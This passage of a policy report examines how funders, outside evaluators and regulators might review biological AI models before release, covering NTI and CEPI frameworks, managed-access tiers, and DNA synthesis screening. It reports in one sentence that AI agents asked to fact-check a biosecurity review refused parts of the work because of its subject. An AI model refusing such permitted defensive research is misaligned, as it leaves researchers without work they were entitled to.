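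Such a body could maintain a shared set of tests, keep a list of qualified evaluators and store results too hazardous to publish. Rosetta Commons, whose member laboratories already develop protein-modelling software together, would be a natural host for the tests, but its members build the models, so it would be a poor judge of them.

Membership fees would not raise much from universities. Drug companies benefit from public models and could afford the fees, but they may see little reason to fund reviews of other developers' models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founders, because philanthropy is unpredictable and too small. Frontier companies have some interest in extending such a fund to biology, since their agents can operate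 biological tools. But Google DeepMind would then help pay for assessments of models that compete with AlphaFold, and AEF-1 handles that kind of tie least well.

A pooled fund stops a developer from paying its own reviewer directly, but the reviewer could disagree with the members only if they committed the money several years ahead, let the body that runs the fund assign evaluators, and gave up any vote on what the evaluators publish. Frontier companies haven't gone that far. The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments leaves each developer to decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them.

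Splitting the work would be safer. The shared body would write the tests and hold the funds, while separate organisations would assess the models and publish their findings. A member that disliked a finding could still resign. It would lose access to the tests and perhaps some goodwill, but a university group could put its model weights online without either.

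## Review required by funders

Several biosecurity researchers want funders of biological AI models to require a risk review before work begins, because a university group can more easily do without a shared testing body than without funding.

### Why funders have a stronger hold

A funder reads about a model before anyone has built it, when the group can still leave hazardous data out of the training set. The funder can also write conditions into the grant agreement and pay for the extra work those conditions require. An outside evaluator who finds a problem a week before release can do neither, and a journal editor usually learns of the model even later.

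According to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, most funders conduct no rigorous biosecurity review when deciding on grants and have no agreed best practice to follow.

Hanke and colleagues think early review suits biological AI models particularly well because many of them have one stated purpose. Researchers built EVEScape to predict which viral mutations would escape the immune system, so anyone who read the plan could have named its main capability of concern before training began. Frontier language models are harder to judge in advance because some of their hazardous abilities emerge without anyone aiming for them. Grant applicants also have to promise results, so a group that tells scientific reviewers its model will outperform every public tool would struggle to convince risk reviewers that the model will add nothing new.

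Supporters of early review also consider it fairer to developers. A group that learns in its first month that it must offer managed access can budget for it. If it learns this when the paper is finished, it may already have promised the weights to collaborators.

### From trigger to conditions

Hanke and colleagues propose a five-step review. It starts only if developers can reasonably expect a planned model to have a capability of concern, or if they will train it on data above level 0 of the Biosecurity Data Levels. The data criterion takes less judgement because developers know what is in a dataset but have to guess what a model will learn from it. In a university, the head of the project would flag the model and a review board would help. A funder could also start a review after reading the application. A company would rely on an ethics board. The scheme would be voluntary at first and,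 if trials showed that it worked, would become compulsory for models that could contribute to a pandemic.

Reviewers score the model's risk by considering how many capabilities of concern it is likely to have, how severe they are, and how many kinds of pathogen they would apply to. Large amounts of good, sensitive data raise the score, as does a plan for open release or a realistic prospect of beating the best public model. Planned safeguards lower it. This rule is slightly circular, because the score is supposed to help decide which safeguards the model needs. A group that promised managed access might score so low that nobody then required it. Reviewers could avoid this problem by scoring the model twice, once without the safeguards and once with them.

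The benefit review has less existing work to draw on. Hanke and colleagues borrow from a tool that RAND designed for laboratory research, in which reviewers ask whether a project would improve vaccines, treatments, diagnosis or early warning of outbreaks, how soon, and by how much compared with existing methods. Developers would have to show a clear near-term use in public health, a demanding standard for basic research because its uses often appear years later in other laboratories. Reviewers would also ask whether a less risky project could bring similar benefits.

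Reviewers then combine the two scores into one overall judgement, which can also reflect considerations that can't be expressed as a number. Hanke and colleagues give no formula for this and acknowledge that quantitative scores and decision thresholds need more research.

The last step is to choose measures in proportion to the risk. Some limit what the model learns, for example by leaving out data or penalising the model during training for learning harmful sequences. Others block harmful requests or outputs, which works only if the developer keeps control of the model. Developers can also restrict who gets the model, or put it in a trusted research environment, a closed system where scientists can run the model but can't copy it. As a last resort, reviewers could recommend that nobody build the model.

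### A proposal for a model like EVEScape

A fictional university group applies for a grant to build a model like EVEScape. The model would predict immune escape in one family of viruses that infects people, to help vaccine designers prepare for new variants. The group will train it on public sequences and on unpublished measurements that a collaborating laboratory has already made. The group plans to release the weights openly.

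The proposal clearly triggers a review. The model is meant to predict immune escape, which experts ranked among the most worrying capabilities in an exercise that Hanke and colleagues cite. The measurements would also put the training data well above level 0. The funder sends the proposal to a vaccine researcher and a biosecurity specialist, neither of whom knows the group.

| Point to judge | Vaccine researcher | Biosecurity specialist |
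|---|---|---|
| Severity | Moderate: past outbreaks stayed small | High: a variant that escapes immunity could spread much further |
| Range of pathogens | Narrow: one family | Wider: others could retrain the model on related families |
| Advance on public tools | Small | Large: no public tool has learned from these measurements |
| Unpublished data | Lower the risk: nobody else can rebuild the model | Raise the risk: the capability doesn't exist elsewhere yet |
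| Open weights | Raise the risk | Raise the risk |
| Benefit | High: a manufacturer wants the predictions | Moderate: clinical trials delay new vaccines more than predictions do |

Reviewers can settle some of these differences with the framework. Hanke and colleagues tell reviewers to assume that developers will meet their goals, so if the group promises a large advance, the vaccine researcher can't call it small. The specialist also has the better argument about the unpublished data, because keeping the data private would protect little if anyone could download a model trained on them. But reviewers can't use the framework to determine how far a future variant would spread, or what is delaying vaccines for this family.

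The method of combining the scores also matters. Suppose the vaccine researcher gives the risk 3 out of 5 and the benefit 5, while the specialist gives the risk 4 and the benefit 3. Subtracting risk from benefit produces +2 for the vaccine researcher and −1 for the specialist. The average is +0.5, which looks like mild approval and hides their disagreement. If the funder instead restricted every model to which any reviewer gave a risk of 4, the benefit scores would not affect the decision.

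Choosing a safeguard is also difficult. The simplest would be to leave out the sensitive data, but models built for one worrying purpose, which are also the easiest to identify in advance, will often need that data to work. For these models, the realistic choice is between open release and some form of restricted access.

Hanke and colleagues suggest "if-then" commitments, which could help the two reviewers agree. Before training, the group would promise to offer only managed access if tests showed that the model could predict successful variants of viruses outside its training data. The vaccine researcher expects the model to fail such a test and the specialist expects it to pass, so both can accept the condition. They would still need to agree on the test and the passing score before anyone saw the results.

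### What funders require now

NTI and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, launched the International Bio Funders Compact on 20 June 2024. CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) names two other founding signatories, Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund. NTI describes the coalition as growing, but in August 2026 its page listed only CEPI and those two funds, none of which is a government research agency. Sentinel Bio also funded Epoch AI's survey and NTI's work on managed access, which means much of the activity in this field depends on one donor.

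Signatories of NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) promise to review biosafety and biosecurity before they fund a project and to check on it afterwards. They also promise to put someone in charge of this work, write a plan for it and share what they learn. The compact suggests clauses that would let a funder suspend or end a grant after a major violation. It mentions computational research only briefly, in cases where the research has "potentially harmful applications when transitioning from digital designs to physical biological systems". A group that trains a model but never makes anything physical could argue that this doesn't apply to it.

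NTI has since published instructions for carrying out the first promise, *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026). Its first question is whether the research is entirely computational. If it is, the funder should use whatever other guidelines it has, because NTI's guidance for such work is "still under development". NTI also excludes AI-enabled design that could lead to physical products, and promises a separate framework for that. The guidance nevertheless mentions computational comparisons of existing viruses as a possible safer substitute for risky experiments.

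NTI's *Risky Business*, a short introduction to the guidance, leaves out the question about computational work. It tells funders to ask about dangerous pathogens, modifications that make them more dangerous, and agents of unknown risk, and to end the review if every answer is no. A busy funder could therefore decide that a model involves no pathogen and clear it within minutes.

CEPI's *AI tool risk identification* (2026), a form dated 2 February, requires applicants seeking money for an AI tool to assess its risks and describe their safeguards. They score how much the tool would help an expert do harm, how far it would lower the barrier for a non-expert, and how independently it operates. They must also justify any plan to release it openly and say whether their proposal includes safety testing. CEPI can reject the project, demand an evaluation by outside experts or insist on managed access.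 It may also pay for the measures it requires, which would remove the common objection that they cost too much.

The form's scoring has a weakness, which the immune-escape model illustrates. The final table has five rows, each scored from 1 to 5, and an overall rating with no stated formula. The group does no laboratory work (1), and its tool has little autonomy (1). Suppose it also claims that the benefits greatly outweigh the risks (1), admits a significant increase in the likelihood of harm (4) and thinks the tool lowers the barrier only minimally (2). A simple average would be:

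(1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 2) ÷ 5 = 1.8

Only the score of 4 reflects what an expert could do with the model, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. CEPI's biosecurity staff and scientists review the form and may well notice this, but a rule that any single high score leads to a closer look would be safer.

It is unclear how many applicants have completed the form. In March 2026, CEPI still listed its AI template as in development. According to its *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, CEPI planned to apply its wider biosecurity policy to new grants first and to include it in its standard terms for partners from about mid-2026.

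Public funders ask for less review. UK Research and Innovation leaves most of the judgement to researchers and their institutions. In the United States, the July 2026 policy and the draft biosafety rules from NIH (2026) mostly do not cover purely computational work.

In *Know your scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that, without a new law, NIH, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy could require universities to vet the researchers who use biological AI tools, and could fund the most capable models only if the developer keeps them on a controlled server and does not release the weights openly.

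Some funders' rules on AI do not address the risk of models that applicants propose to build. The Chan Zuckerberg Biohub's *AI guidelines for RFA applicants*, for example, encourages scientists to use AI tools when they prepare applications. Hanke and colleagues would like Biohub, which also develops biological models, to test a review process like theirs.

### Cheap hosting as an inducement

Funders can also reward developers for restricting access to a model. In its managed-access framework of January 2026, NTI recommends that funders offer free or cheap computing to host models whose developers follow suitable access procedures, and that they pay for new hosting platforms where none exist. The developer decides how risky its own model is, and that risk level determines who may download the whole model and who may use it only through an interface.

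| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may download it | Who may use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad protein or genome model with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
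| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project | The same, with a reason for access |

At level 2, a host would check little more than an email address and an affiliation. At level 4, it would also verify the user's project, for example by asking for grant documents. If its viruses counted as high-risk, the immune-escape model would probably belong at level 4, and the group would have to drop its plan for open weights.

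Only level 1 models should be fully open under the framework, which makes it stricter than it first appears. Evo 2 is a broad genome model, and researchers have validated some of its designs in the laboratory, which NTI treats as a reason to consider a higher level. By this standard, the Arc Institute should have checked who was downloading it. Many protein designers would resist a rule that covered their most useful general models, even if the check took only a minute.

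Hosting has advantages. A scientist without powerful computers or programming skills may find an interface more useful than a file of weights, so a hosted model could reach more people than an open one. The host can also watch for unusual use and keep filters in place. A university group whose students leave every few years would not have to run the checks itself. But NTI's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favour well-known institutions, particularly over those in poorer countries. One interviewee wanted a person rather than a program to make the decisions.

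The offer of hosting will appeal least to groups that can easily do without it. Most biological AI models are small enough to run on modest equipment, and a developer can already post the weights online at little cost. Withholding the weights of a small, cheap model also protects little unless the developer withholds some of the training data, because, as NTI notes, anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can rebuild the model. Funders could make hosting more attractive by providing staff to maintain the model and help its users, which a download site doesn't offer.

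### Researchers who don't flag their models

An anonymised registry of decisions can't help when a project's head doesn't flag a model in order to protect a grant, because the model never enters the registry. More simply, funders can require every applicant who proposes to develop an AI tool to answer the review questions and sign, as CEPI already does. This stops applicants from staying silent about a model, although they can still lie.

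When funders review proposals, they see only the projects that are proposed to them. A typical model is cheap enough that a group might train one with money left over from another grant, or add one halfway through a project on something else. The Compact suggests that funders require grantees to report changes that create new risks. For models, a funder could be more specific and ask grantees to notify it before they train on any data above level 0.

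### Funders who can't judge the answers

Many funders have no one on staff who understands both protein models and biosecurity. NTI wrote its guidance for non-experts, and Hanke and colleagues propose a free "quick scan" tool for models, like those already available for laboratory work. Such tools can identify the many harmless proposals but are less helpful for the few difficult ones, where someone has to decide whether immune escape in a particular family of viruses is a serious worry. For those cases, small funders could share a panel of specialists or pay an outside evaluator, as CEPI can.

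The phrase "reasonably anticipated" is difficult even for specialists. Recent US experience with laboratory research shows the harm vague terms can do. The Society of Environmental Journalists' summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that the White House's July policy worries even some supporters of tighter regulation. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who wants stricter oversight and contributed to NTI's guidance, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

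Hanke and colleagues would give their two independent reviewers standard criteria and worked examples, and use the registry to find out where reviewers still disagree. If only a dozen or so models a year need a review, it will take a long time to learn much from the registry. Hanke and colleagues also suggest trying the process on past models, which could start immediately.

### Work that moves elsewhere

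Slow or inconsistent reviews could drive developers to countries or institutions with weaker oversight. Hanke and colleagues therefore want reviews to be quick, confined to a few models, and adopted by funders in many countries. They also ask the World Health Organization to add computational research to its guidance on dual-use work.

A group can avoid a funder's review without leaving the country by applying to another funder. The Compact partly addresses this by suggesting that signatories share records of research they have declined to fund. This achieves very little with three signatories. If there were thirty, it could make reviews harder to avoid, but one mistaken refusal might also hurt a group's applications to all the others. Funders that share refusals should also share their reasons and the applicant's reply.

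A larger gap is that funders can't require reviews from companies that don't apply for grants. Hanke and colleagues ask these companies to set up ethics boards and review processes, which amounts to self-review. The US government wants to regulate privately funded research too, but Huxiu notes that this would need Congress to act. Investors could take on the funder's role. ImpactAlpha's *With oversight lagging, biotech VCs must lead on safety*, an opinion article, reports that some have begun to ask start-ups about containment, incident response and internal oversight before investing. Those questions suit a laboratory better than a model, and investors hope to profit from a quick release. A large drug company that pays for a model out of its own revenue has no outside funder to question it.

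### Funders with a stake in the result

Funders want their projects to succeed, and a programme officer who chose a proposal may not want to hear that it is dangerous. Hanke and colleagues say little about this kind of conflict of interest. CEPI, for example, has closely overlapping roles. It is building an AI system called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, funds tools for that system and judges their risks, and it also wants vaccines sooner. To its credit, CEPI has brought in RAND to identify ways people could misuse the system, and it plans managed access.

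The US government has gone further for laboratory research. According to Huxiu, the July policy gives an independent board the job of making risk assessments that funding agencies used to make themselves. A private funder could copy the idea on a small scale by letting another funder choose the reviewers for its riskiest proposals.

### Models with no single purpose

Early review is least reliable for foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that the capabilities of concern are less apparent in these models and ask researchers to assess them carefully. Their data criterion catches a foundation model whose training set includes sensitive viruses. But it would miss Evo 2, whose data belong at level 0, and nobody designed Evo 2 for a hazardous purpose. During the risk review, reviewers are supposed to consider whether someone could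 retrain a model to gain a dangerous ability, but a model like Evo 2 might never reach that review.

The simplest fix would be to add a third trigger for review, covering any large foundation model whose developers plan to publish the weights. Few groups train such models, so this would add little work. Reviewers still couldn't predict everything the model would learn, so they would have to rely on if-then commitments and a second review after training. The funder has the least leverage by then, because it has usually paid out most of the money. It could withhold the last instalment until it has seen the test results, but a group that has finished its model may prefer to give up that payment and publish.

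## The argument for compulsory outside review, premise by premise

The proposals to give funders, evaluators or a federal agency a say over biological AI models rest on much the same argument. It concludes that developers of certain models should have to let someone else assess them before release, and it has five premises:

1. Some biological AI models could contribute seriously to large-scale harm.
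2. Self-review will miss or understate this often enough to matter.
3. Outside reviewers would judge better.
4. The gain would exceed the cost to research.
5. No cheaper measure would do as well.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, and independent of the others, should give the whole argument only about a one-in-three chance of being sound (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Supporters can fairly reply that people insure against much less likely events. But insurance is worth buying only if its price is low enough, so this reply depends heavily on the fourth premise.

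### Could the models do serious harm?

The main sceptical paper, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), reviews the public evidence on two ways AI might add to biological risk: chatbots could help someone plan an attack, and biological tools could help someone design a harmful agent. The evidence on chatbots included two controlled studies, with 45 and 100 participants, in which people who had a language model as well as the internet did not do significantly better than people who had the internet alone.

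Peppin and colleagues had much less evidence on biological tools, and their case rests mostly on the practical obstacles to causing harm. Drug designers still get worse results from AlphaFold's predicted structures than from measured ones. Creating a new pathogen takes a well-funded team with several kinds of expertise, and good training data are scarce, expensive and often private. Peppin and colleagues knew of no case of real harm caused with a biological tool. They called such harm a future risk and warned readers not to take the paper as a dismissal. Their 2025 conference version still judged that current models posed no immediate risk.

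Some newer results are hard to reconcile with their view that the tools are brittle. Aharony (2026) lists several in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*. One model, trained only on sequences from before 2020, predicted 66% of the common mutations that later appeared in the part of the COVID-19 virus that attaches to human cells. The most striking is still the Evo team's 16 working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Several differed enough from known viruses that they could plausibly count as new species.

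The bacteriophage result shows that a model can write a complete, working genome, but not that a model could do the same for viruses that infect people, which the developers deliberately kept out of the training data. Most of the sceptics' case about practical obstacles also still holds, since skilled researchers had to make and test nearly 300 genomes, about 94% of which failed. Aharony expects the success rate to rise a good deal, but admits that laboratory skill may remain the real bottleneck and that a single experiment might show the worry to be misplaced.

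Better test scores wouldn't settle this either, because they don't estimate danger. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes a review of hundreds of papers on how far biosecurity tests of AI track real-world risk. Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, still treats the connection between test results and real-world risk as unfinished work.

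The first premise holds only because it uses the word "could". A few kinds of model, such as those that write genomes or predict how viruses will change, could plausibly make a serious contribution to harm, but the evidence doesn't show that any particular released model has made a catastrophe more likely. The possibility of harm is enough to justify asking for a review, since a review is one way to find out whether a model adds to the risk, but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

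### Does self-review miss too much?

There is plenty of evidence that nobody can show these reviews are right, but it doesn't follow that they are wrong. In Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024), *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, four scientists associated with Rosetta Commons described for the US government the developers' own reviews of Evo, AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Protein Set Transformer. They report that the reviews had no common method, no laboratory confirmation and no risk threshold fixed in advance. As far as they could tell, every evaluation began after the developer had trained the model.

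To prove that a self-review was wrong, someone with better tests would have to show that a model was dangerous after its developer had cleared it. The records of Evo and ESM3 come close to this in different ways.

Evo's developers left some viruses out of its training data as a safeguard. Other scientists showed that this safeguard was weak by retraining the model on viruses that had been left out. But they used a harmless family of viruses, and nobody showed that the retrained model was dangerous.

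EvolutionaryScale's experts supported releasing the small open version of ESM3, but Qureshi and colleagues later argued, on admittedly subjective grounds, that ESM3 posed a systemic risk. Neither episode is a documented case of a developer approving its own model and later tests showing that the model was dangerous.

This is only mildly reassuring, because Aharony finds little published work that measures what these models can do for an attacker. Even a thorough check of past reviews would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose somebody re-examined the dozen or so documented risk assessments from outside the frontier companies and found no mistakes. A process that went wrong 22% of the time would still produce twelve clean results about once in 20 tries:

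0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

So the true error rate could be from zero to about a fifth, and that assumes the dozen are a fair sample, which they probably aren't. RAND knows which tools its Global Risk Index rated red, so it could produce a more informative figure by finding out how many of them had passed a self-review. It could publish that figure without naming the tools.

The second premise has better support in cases where developers held no review. Outside the frontier companies, only about 1% of the models in Epoch AI's survey had a documented risk assessment, and developers who don't look for problems are unlikely to find them. This supports making review compulsory but doesn't show who should carry it out. The second premise still lacks evidence as a claim about the reviews that developers do hold.

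### Would outsiders judge better?

Protein designers themselves provide some of the best support for the third premise. Curtis and colleagues argue that a useful evaluation has to start with what skills, money and laboratory access plausible attackers have, and why they would use an AI model rather than an older method. They add that such an assessment is beyond their purview. If the designers can't do this part, somebody else has to. Outsiders may also report their findings more frankly, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did once the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them.

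Outsiders don't have good tests either. Curtis and colleagues point out that the models have little in common. RFdiffusion designs the backbone of a new protein, ProteinMPNN suggests sequences that would fold into a given backbone, and AlphaFold 2 predicts structure from sequence, so no single test would suit all three. Evaluators also can't reuse the refusal tests they use on chatbots, because an amino acid sequence doesn't show what the user wants it for, and a structure predictor that withheld some structures would not be working as intended.

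Rivera (2025) reaches a similar view in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research group. Rivera notes that scientists usually score these models by how well their rankings of mutations match laboratory results, and that such scores are hard to turn into a judgement of risk. Rivera would rather test how much a tool helps a non-expert design something hazardous. Few such tests exist for biological models, and researchers would need money to develop them.

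People with the right skills are also scarce. According to Aharony, most are still training in universities or earning large salaries in industry. The first outside reviewers might therefore borrow both their tests and their staff from the developers.

Researchers could test whether developers or outside reviewers forecast more accurately. Using an open model whose developer left out some training data, the developer and an outside team would each write down how much of the missing ability they expect the model to regain after retraining. A third group would then retrain it on a harmless family of viruses and see whose forecast was closer. Twenty or thirty such forecasts would be more informative than arguments about expertise. Without them, the claim that outsiders would be more accurate lacks evidence, although the claim that they would be more candid has some support from other fields.

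### Is the gain worth the cost?

Protein designers would bear much of the burden of compulsory review, and one small survey gives some idea of their views on restrictions. In November 2024, scientists at a protein-design meeting in Copenhagen could open a two-minute questionnaire through a QR code on the auditorium screen. Curtis and colleagues then shared the questionnaire online with the wider Rosetta Commons community. About 75% of the responses came from the meeting.

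| Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How familiar are you with biosecurity? | 54 | A majority at least moderately familiar |
| Has published research ever concerned you on safety or security grounds? | 53 | About half, at least once |
| Can you evaluate the safety and security of your own research? | 54 | A majority confident |
| Is it sometimes justified to limit access to protein-design tools on these grounds? | 54 | Opinion widely spread |
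| Were the reasons given for past limits credible? | 51 | Most thought not |

The 53 respondents are a small, non-random sample of Rosetta Commons, which has hundreds of members. Even in a random sample of that size, "about half" could be off by 13 percentage points either way. Curtis and colleagues add that many respondents may use these tools without building them. The published questions concern limits on access, and someone who dislikes such limits might not mind a review.

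The distrust in the last row is partly an argument for outside review. Some researchers suspect that companies cite biosecurity to protect a commercial advantage. They doubted, for example, that safety was Google DeepMind's only reason for withholding the weights of AlphaMissense, which predicts whether mutations in human proteins cause disease. An outside reviewer could check a company's safety claim, and sceptical scientists would have more reason to believe the reviewer's finding.

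Rivera describes the drawbacks of restricting a model in more detail. Under managed access, an academic group would have to pay for servers, build an interface and keep it running, probably without extra staff. It would also have to decide which strangers to trust. Other scientists couldn't easily adapt the model, and some might waste time rebuilding it, as happened when researchers created OpenFold to reproduce AlphaFold 2. Rivera concludes that managed access is out of proportion to the risk of current tools. Curtis and colleagues worry that a small group with no means of controlling access might not release its model at all. The two papers are not entirely independent, since Rivera interviewed Curtis and Johnson.

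But these drawbacks come from restricting a model, and a review that ends in approval causes few of them. Rivera recommends compulsory review for a narrow class of federally funded projects. Institutions would weigh the risks before the grant, and someone would test the model before release. Rivera also says the Commerce Department could require private developers of potentially dangerous models to submit to government testing, but officials and scientists would first have to agree on which capabilities matter. So the EBRC paper, which is largely about keeping safeguards proportionate, supports something close to the argument's conclusion.

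Every review causes delay, and the total delay depends mostly on how many models the rule covers. If each review took six weeks, a dozen models would wait 72 weeks in total. All 1,196 in Epoch AI's survey would wait about 138 years, nearly all of it for models that pose no serious risk. Delay would do the most harm in an outbreak. Curtis and colleagues think the model EVEscape might have let scientists foresee new COVID-19 variants, so any compulsory scheme would need a fast route for emergencies.

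Precautions against misuse can also obstruct people working on defence. Turner asked a group of AI agents to check the facts in the review of biosecurity tests, but nearly every model refused some of the work because of the subject, so Turner did the checking by hand. Chatbot filters caused those refusals, but a nervous review board could easily make the same mistake.

Some work might also move abroad. Files cross borders more easily than laboratories, students and grants do. A typical biological model takes so little computing power that a foreign partner could train it and post the weights for people everywhere to download. A national rule could therefore lose much of its benefit even if hardly any scientists left. Curtis and colleagues, whose respondents were mostly European, want guidelines that work across legal systems, but these would be hard to achieve.

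Supporters of review can answer all this with a simple calculation. Suppose a review and the delay it causes cost $200,000, and a pandemic would cost $1 trillion. The review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a pandemic by:

$200,000 ÷ $1 trillion = 1 in 5 million

The same calculation applies to the delay that outside review causes. If the delay had a 1 in 5 million chance of holding up a tool that would have prevented a pandemic, the benefit of review would disappear. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so the size of the possible harm isn't enough to decide whether review should be compulsory.

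If the first three premises are true, the fourth probably holds for a quick review of a few models a year. It does not hold for a review of every biological AI model or, on Rivera's reasoning, for any scheme that makes managed access the default for current tools.

### Would a cheaper measure do as well?

The main alternative is to rely on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the protein designers favoured in their 2024 commitments. Curtis and colleagues cite the protein designer David Baker and the geneticist George Church in support of this approach. On this view, the most urgent tasks may be to get suppliers everywhere to screen their orders and to keep records of what people buy. Those records would help investigators even when the screening had missed something.

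Screening works on designs from any model, including those whose weights are already public. This is a large advantage over model review, which can only affect future releases. Screening also leaves developers free to publish. If it worked well everywhere, the case for compulsory model review would be much weaker.

It doesn't yet, although the law has become stricter. US screening began in 2010 as voluntary guidance. Edward You, who represented the FBI in that work, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that officials did much less about customers' intentions than about dangerous sequences. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what the November 2026 policy demands of federally funded researchers and their certified suppliers:

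- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) with software that NIST has verified.
- They must check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
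- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, so a supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also change the policy without asking Congress.

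*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting in *Science*, quotes several specialists who have found other gaps. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST has the money for the job. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the length limit leaves a way around the rules. Gigi Gronvall notes that people can alter DNA without ordering it, and that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. She would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

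Congress could close the largest gap. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending in November 2026, and NTI wants Congress to merge them into a law that covers every supplier. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, one proposal, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would make all companies that sell synthetic DNA to US customers screen their orders, and would have testers try to get past the screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make DNA, signed a June letter calling for compulsory screening.

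Rules in other countries are patchy. In 2025 Rivera found that Britain had issued guidance and New Zealand was considering a law, but that few governments had any means of enforcement. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks US rules could spread anyway, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), of the funder Sentinel Bio, aim in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even then, nearly a fifth of suppliers might not, and an attacker needs only one, so Monrad and her colleagues also want it to be hard for outsiders to tell which suppliers are lax.

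AI-designed sequences are a further difficulty, because screening software mostly looks for similarity to known threats. In a study that Rivera cites, several popular programs missed more than 10% of AI-redesigned dangerous sequences before an update. Rivera concludes that screening is essential but shouldn't be the only checkpoint. A second imperfect barrier can help a lot. If screening missed 10% of dangerous attempts and model review missed half, only 5% would get past both:

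0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

This assumes that screening and review fail independently. They may not, because a protein unlike anything in nature is hard for a screener to recognise and for a reviewer to judge.

At present, then, screening alone wouldn't work as well as screening plus a competent review. Another cheaper measure would be for a law or a funder to require developers to review their own models and publish the results. Curtis and colleagues suggest a similar but voluntary scheme, in which researchers would commit to an evaluation plan before building a model. Government agencies would supply standard tests and expert advice, and funders could favour applicants who took part.

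A compulsory version would address missing reviews and developers who decide what counts as a bad result after seeing it. It wouldn't give developers a better understanding of attackers or remove their incentive to reach a favourable conclusion. It would therefore capture most of the benefit of outside review at a fraction of the cost if the main problem is that reviews don't happen, but would achieve much less if the main problem is that developers interpret their results too favourably. Nobody has measured which of these failures is more common, so the fifth premise lacks evidence too.
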